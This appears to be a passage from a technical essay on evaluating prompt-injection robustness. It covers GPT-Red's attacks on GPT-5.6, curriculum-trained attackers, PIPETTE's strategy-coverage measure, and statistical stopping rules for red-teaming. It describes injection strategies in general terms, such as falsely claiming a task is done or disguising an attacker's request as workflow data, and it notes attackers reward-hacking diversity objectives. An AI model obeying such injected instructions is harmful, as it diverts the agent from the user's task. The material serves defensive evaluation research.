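After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in a held-out exercise based on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran for human attackers. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, continuing a steady decline that began with GPT-5.3. *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human attackers in 13%. Those percentages count scenarios, while the figure for GPT-5.6 averages over attempts, so the 84% and 4% figures aren't directly comparable.

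The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the attack success rate as about 3.8% per attempt and notes that many attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be 44%. Successes usually cluster in the more vulnerable scenarios, which makes the true figure lower.

The low rate is hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red's weights had never been updated against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise an attack within the exercise, but it had no further training to learn a new approach. A success rate is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. It falls when the defender becomes stronger, but also when this particular attacker runs out of strategies.

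OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5.6 give very different rates. Its most capable version, Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On attacks and types of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, including the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. It also resisted every attack in the competition's dataset of human attacks, except one that the judge had misgraded. But those attacks were fixed, and *AutoPI* (2026) cautions that a fixed set measures robustness only to an unchanging distribution of attacks. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5, while an attacker that could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts succeeded on 65%. Sixty-four independent attempts at 0.49% would succeed on only about 27%, so most of the increase came from adapting the injections.

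Later figures from outside OpenAI's evaluation show a smaller improvement. In benchmark results relayed by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, an attacker using indirect injections succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have benefited from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison doesn't measure the whole effect of this kind of training. But it suggests that the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was much larger against GPT-Red than against other attackers.

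Comparing models from different developers also requires caution, because an attacker's training affects which models look weak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this warning about its own tests, which used an attacker that the security company Gray Swan had trained against Claude models.

An experiment from September 2026 shows directly how an attacker's limits can make a defender look safe. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker with PISmith, which adds an entropy bonus to GRPO. The defenders were Luna and Terra, two other versions of GPT-5.6. The attacker never succeeded when trained directly against either one, so every reward was zero and it learned nothing. They then trained it against a series of increasingly robust defenders, keeping its weights from one stage to the next. The table shows how often at least one of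 ten attempts succeeded on AgentDyn.

| Defenders, in order of training | Success against Luna | Success against Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final target | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then the final target | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Each column has the same defender throughout, so the attacker's training accounts for the difference between 0% and 45% against Terra. Ordering the defenders from weak to strong worked only if the attacker could already succeed occasionally against the next one, and GPT-4o-mini was too easy to prepare the attacker for Luna. Terra is less robust than Sol on the benchmark that Schneier cites, so the 45% isn't comparable to OpenAI's figures for Sol.

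This result raises a doubt about the restarts in Active Attacks. Yin and colleagues' attacker keeps its skills as it moves to harder defenders, but Yun and colleagues' attacker loses them at each restart, just as its defender becomes stronger. If a restarted attacker finds nothing, the repairs may have worked, or the attacker may lack the reward it needs to learn, which is the problem that stopped direct training against Terra. Running the next round twice, once with a restarted attacker and once with the previous one, would help to separate these explanations.

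For GPT-Red, the most direct test would be to resume its training against GPT-5.6 and see whether its success rate recovers, as it did after the dips in the earlier experiments. Only OpenAI can currently run this test because, as Yin and colleagues note, the company has not released GPT-Red or the details of its training recipe.

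## Whether varied wording means varied attacks: PIPETTE and the measurement of coverage

An attacker that has run out of strategies can still produce new text indefinitely. A tester with a hundred successful attacks therefore needs to know how many different weaknesses they exploit.

Two harmless sets of requests show why wording is a poor guide. Suppose someone wants a friend to drive them to the station. The first set gives one reason in three wordings:

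- "It's pouring, so could I get a lift?"
- "Any chance of a ride in this downpour?"
- "I'd be soaked if I walked to the station."

The second set gives three reasons in almost the same words:

- "Could you drive me to the station because it is raining?"
- "Could you drive me to the station because my bag is heavy?"
- "Could you drive me to the station because my train leaves soon?"

No two-word sequence occurs twice in the first set. In the second, the request about rain shares seven of its ten two-word sequences with each of the others. SelfBLEU would therefore score the first set as much more varied. But a friend who doesn't accept rain as an excuse would reject every request in the first set and only a third of those in the second. Embedding distance might do better here, but it can also overstate variety. Replacing the station with an airport or a dentist would increase the distance between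 the requests about rain without adding a new reason.

### How PIPETTE identifies strategies

The same thing happens with prompt injections. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced an attacker called RL-Hammer, reports that attackers tend to reward-hack diversity objectives by changing the wording or capitalization of an attack they already use, or by putting irrelevant text in front of it. In *PIPETTE*, published in November 2026, Lipeng He, Yihan Wang and colleagues try to measure the variety of strategies directly.

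PIPETTE first has a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent from the user's task. One injection might falsely state that the task is already finished, and another might present the attacker's request as routine workflow information. The descriptions leave out details such as account numbers, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. An embedding model then turns each description into a vector.

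Many of these descriptions are near-duplicates, and some combine several strategies. To separate them, the researchers use sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of vectors that can be combined to reproduce all the others:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

The columns of $X$ are the description vectors, the columns of $D$ are 32 basic strategies, and $\Gamma$ holds the weights that combine them. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large weights, so that each description draws on only a few strategies. A language model then writes a name and a description for each one, and the researchers merge strategies that are nearly the same.

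To check whether this dictionary covers a new attack, they find the five basic strategies that best reconstruct it. Another language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely those strategies account for the attack. The Explainability Score is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. It extracted 16,901 attack techniques from 32 papers and compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic ones. As the dictionary drew on more of the older attacks, its average rating on newer attacks rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5.

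### Coverage levels off while attacks keep succeeding

PIPETTE applied the score to RL-Hammer and to PISmith, the attacker with an entropy bonus. It built a new dictionary every 25 training steps from all the successful attacks up to that point, and scored each dictionary on ChatInject, a set of injections that imitate chat formatting and that neither attacker had seen.

RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 when it trained against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 and 0.77 respectively. The plateau in Adversarial Déjà Vu, a rating of 4.35 out of 5, rescales to 0.84, so its dictionary had accounted for most of the newer attacks by then, whereas RL-Hammer levelled off while most of ChatInject was still unexplained.

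PISmith's decline reveals a weakness in the measure. Each dictionary used all the attacks behind the previous one plus more, so a pure measure of coverage could not have fallen. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the reconstruction error. The dictionary has room for only 32 basic strategies, so it may fill them with variations of common attacks and represent a rare one badly, even though the attacker found it. The score therefore depends on both how many strategies an attacker has found and how often it uses each one.

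The rating scale can also hide progress. Under the grader's instructions, an attack with two of its three critical components covered gets a 2, minus 1 for the missing component. The resulting rating of 1 rescales to zero, the same as if the dictionary covered nothing. The researchers have not checked the grader against human ratings. ChatInject is a single family of attacks, so a high score on it doesn't establish coverage of others.

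### Rewarding strategies outside the dictionary

PIPETTE's attacker trains against a frozen defender and earns a coverage reward in addition to its reward for success:

$$R_{\text{cov}}(x) = S(x)\,\big(1 - \text{ES}(D,x)\big)$$

Here $S(x)$ is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $\text{ES}(D,x)$ is its Explainability Score under the current dictionary. A reworded version of a known strategy has an Explainability Score close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra, while a successful attack that the dictionary can't explain earns almost the full reward. Multiplying by $S(x)$ prevents the attacker from collecting the reward with gibberish, provided the success check is sound. The researchers normalize each reward separately, as in GDPO, and keep PISmith's entropy bonus.

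PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. It keeps the earlier descriptions and adds new ones only from attacks that score below 0.5, so that repeated strategies don't crowd out the rest. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one strategy outside it and repeat that strategy for the rest of training. Padmakumar and colleagues' diversity term had the same flaw. If the dictionary were built only from recent attacks, the attacker could return to old strategies once they had dropped out of it.

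The attacker writes 1,800 injections between rebuilds, and the thousandth use of a new strategy gets the same coverage reward as the first. So mode collapse can still occur within each interval, although the repeated strategy stops getting that reward at the next rebuild.

The changing dictionary also means that the attacker has no fixed target distribution, and PIPETTE offers no convergence proof. If the attacker exhausted the strategies it could reach, the coverage reward would be close to zero for every attack, and the attacker could settle on a single strategy that earns the success reward. Separate normalization would then also amplify stray differences in the grader's ratings, as it can with AdvGRPO's scores. As with curiosity rewards, the tester should keep the attacks from the whole run and not rely on the final attacker.

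### Did broader coverage produce better defenders?

The researchers trained defenders on each attacker's collection, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL), and then tested them with ChatInject and two automated attackers that adapt to the defender. The table shows the highest of the three success rates. "Tasks broken" is the share of 560 training tasks on which the attacker succeeded at least once.

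| Source of attacks | Qwen: tasks broken | Qwen: after SFT | Qwen: after RL | Llama: tasks broken | Llama: after SFT | Llama: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 15.0% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 12.5% | 47.5% | 27.3% | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| PIPETTE | 70.5% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 41.1% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer with Qwen, yet the defender trained on its attacks with reinforcement learning was much weaker. The other three comparisons between them are too close to mean much, because they differ by only one or two of the 40 test tasks, and each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent. In every column, its defender lost on three to six fewer tasks than the better of the other two.

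These results don't establish that the coverage reward made PIPETTE's attacks more varied. At each step, PIPETTE's attacker practised on 12 tasks, while the others practised on four. Over 250 steps, it met each training task about five times on average, and the others fewer than two. That alone could have led to more varied attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling. They report no run without the coverage reward or with a fixed dictionary, either of which would test the central idea.

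The ablation instead concerns the defender's training. All the trained versions in the next table were trained with reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks. "Reasoning checks" train the defender to look for instructions in outside data and to confirm that each action serves the user's task. "Word-level feedback" rewards the tokens that the defender would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection.

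| Qwen3-4B defender | ChatInject success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With reasoning checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With word-level feedback too | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

The outcome reward accounts for most of the fall in attack success, while the additions mainly help the defender finish its work. With the full method, the stronger adaptive attacker's success rate on the 40 tasks fell from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B. That attacker had 248 attempts per task but used a model with only 4 billion parameters, so a more capable model might succeed more often.

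### What the other measures detect

PIPETTE's score is one of several ways to group attacks, and each has its own blind spots.

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct attacks | Near-copies of the same prompt | One strategy applied to many topics |
| Hazard categories | The range of harms | The range of methods |
| Strategy labels | How evenly the attacker uses known strategies | Strategies outside the list |
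| Explainability Score | Whether known strategies account for other attacks | Strategies absent from those other attacks |
| Success against other defenders | Weaknesses that models share | How many strategies produced the success |
| New attacks on a retrained defender | Gaps in the collection that leave the defender exposed | Gaps that the new attacks don't exploit |

The number of distinct attacks found depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as one. The embedding model can inflate this number by separating prompts that differ only in topic, or lower it by merging prompts that apply different strategies to the same topic. A judge that mistakes harmless replies for successful attacks also inflates it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore has experts check a sample for false positives, and reports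 the false-positive rate beside the number of unique failures and the number of threat categories reached.

Category counts need no embedding model, but they depend on a judge to recognize both the failure and its category. Active Attacks, for example, got credit for an extra category because its judge flagged an ordinary question about tetanus. Even with a perfect judge, an attacker that used one role-play strategy in six categories would get the same count as an attacker that used six strategies.

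*ASPIRE* (2026) classifies successful injections in three ways: by consequence, by method and by where they entered the agent's data. For each classification it computes the normalized entropy, which is 1 when the attacks are spread evenly over all $K$ categories:

$$-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of attacks in category $k$. Small samples make an attacker look narrower than it is. Five attacks can fill at most five of ten categories, for a score of no more than 0.70, even if the attacker uses all ten equally often. ASPIRE corrects for this. The correction can't repair bad labels, and a labeller that splits one strategy between two categories will make an attacker look more varied. Labels can nevertheless show differences that distances hide. Tava's attack diversity retention, which tracks the average distance between attacks on the same goal, was almost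 identical in two runs with very different mixtures of strategies.

Testing the same attacks on several defenders requires no embeddings or labels. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) did this with eight models, most of them released in 2024, in *AutoRed*. An existing set of attacks from CodeChameleon succeeded 87% of the time against DeepSeek's chat model but only 2% against Llama 3 70B. The researchers' own prompts, which they selected for predicted success against six smaller models, succeeded between 44% and 84% of the time.

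High success on many models shows that the attacks transfer, but not that they are varied, since one prompt that worked everywhere would score 100%. If success is low, the attacks may work only on the original model. All these figures also rely on a single judge, Llama Guard 2, whose errors could favour one set of prompts over another.

Retraining the defender and attacking it again comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but the result depends on the training method. With the same PIPETTE attacks, worst-case attack success against Qwen was 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 20% after reinforcement learning, a larger gap than most between attack collections. If the same judge scores both the training and the test, the defender may have learned to satisfy that judge.

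### When new strategies stop appearing

Suppose a tester can reliably label strategies and has collected 1,000 successful attacks from a frozen attacker. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and attributed in part to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next successful attack will use a new strategy. To calculate it, the tester only needs to count the strategies that have appeared exactly once.

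Let $p_k$ be the probability that a successful attack uses strategy $k$. In $N$ independent attacks, strategy $k$ appears exactly once with probability $Np_k(1-p_k)^{N-1}$. If $\phi_1$ is the number of strategies that appear once, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi_1]}{N} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{N-1}$$

Each term on the right is the probability that $N-1$ attacks miss strategy $k$ and the next one uses it. Their sum is the chance of seeing a new strategy after $N-1$ attacks, which is almost the same as the chance after $N$. If 20 of the 1,000 attacks use a strategy that no other attack uses, the estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%.

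The estimate needs no assumption about how many strategies exist, but its guarantee is weak. Under a bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the error with 1,000 attacks is at most 16 percentage points with 95% confidence, so the true chance could be as high as 18%. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 64,000 attacks, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound. Small samples are especially risky. If the first five attacks all use the same strategy, no strategy has appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) therefore warns that a stopping rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early.

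Labelling errors can raise or lower the estimate. If the labeller invents a separate strategy name for each of ten attacks out of the 1,000, the estimate rises by one percentage point. If it assigns every unfamiliar attack to the nearest known strategy, the estimate falls towards zero and the tester stops too soon.

### Checking repeatedly and stopping

A tester usually wants to check the estimate often and stop when it is low enough. Stopping this way invalidates an ordinary confidence bound, because each check is another opportunity for the estimate to be low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid no matter when the tester stops.

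Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose the tester wants to reject the claim that at least 5% of tests would reveal a new kind of failure. In a simple version, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which grows by 5% after each test that reveals nothing new and shrinks by 95% after each one that does. If the claim is true, these bets lose money or break even on average, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, and doing so is good evidence against the claim. Reaching 20 units takes 62 consecutive tests without a new failure, close to the 60 required by the $3/N$ bound. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that the gambler can recover from a burst of new failures at the beginning.

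Li and colleagues tested it on records of coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. They also allow for an unreliable judge by having people check a random sample of its verdicts. This reduced the number of human verdicts to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Every real failure must have some chance of being checked by a person, because otherwise a kind that the judge always misses would never be found.

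### Why a learning attacker breaks the estimate

Both methods assume that the source of the tests stays the same, so the chance of a new failure can only fall as the record grows. Li and colleagues' proof depends on this. When the attacker is still learning, the chance can rise. If an attacker collapses and writes 1,000 attacks with the same strategy, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. But if a coverage reward or a change in the defender then makes that strategy unrewarding, the next hundred attacks may contain several new strategies. The opposite error occurs if an attacker tries 20 strategies once each and then collapses. The strategies that appear only once keep the estimate above zero, although the attacker has stopped exploring.

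Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by generating huge numbers of inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each newly discovered program behaviour like a new species in an ecological survey. Many fuzzers favour inputs similar to those that have already revealed something, which biases the estimates. *STADS* found that this bias shrank as discoveries slowed. This may not hold for a trained attacker, because its discoveries can slow when its distribution collapses.

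Li and colleagues' method can account for a change in the source of tests if the tester knows how much more or less likely the change made each test. Language models provide these probabilities, but an untrained attacker and a trained one can differ enormously in how likely they are to produce the same prompt. Limiting the ratio of the two probabilities to 10 would mean drawing at least a tenth of the prompts from the untrained attacker. In the simple betting example, the tester would then need about 600 tests without a new failure, of which about 60 must come from the untrained attacker. Those 60 would have been enough on their own, and the result would still describe only what the untrained attacker might find.

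A better approach is to freeze the trained attacker, draw new, independent attacks from it and apply the estimate to those. The result would be valid for that attacker but, like the $3/N$ bound, would give no information about strategies it can't produce.

Published uses of these estimates come close to this kind of test. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that applies the Good–Turing estimate to AI evaluation in general, but their own experiment covers coding sessions rather than deliberate attacks. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) studies red teaming but uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for survival times. It estimates the share of harmful goals for which an attack succeeds within a given number of strategies. When that share levels off, further strategies from the same list rarely help, though one outside it still might.

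Comparing an attacker's collection with attacks from an independent source is the way to look for strategies that the attacker can't find. For example, RL-Hammer's Explainability Score was only 0.20 on ChatInject, even though the score had stopped rising, which on its own might have suggested that little remained to find.
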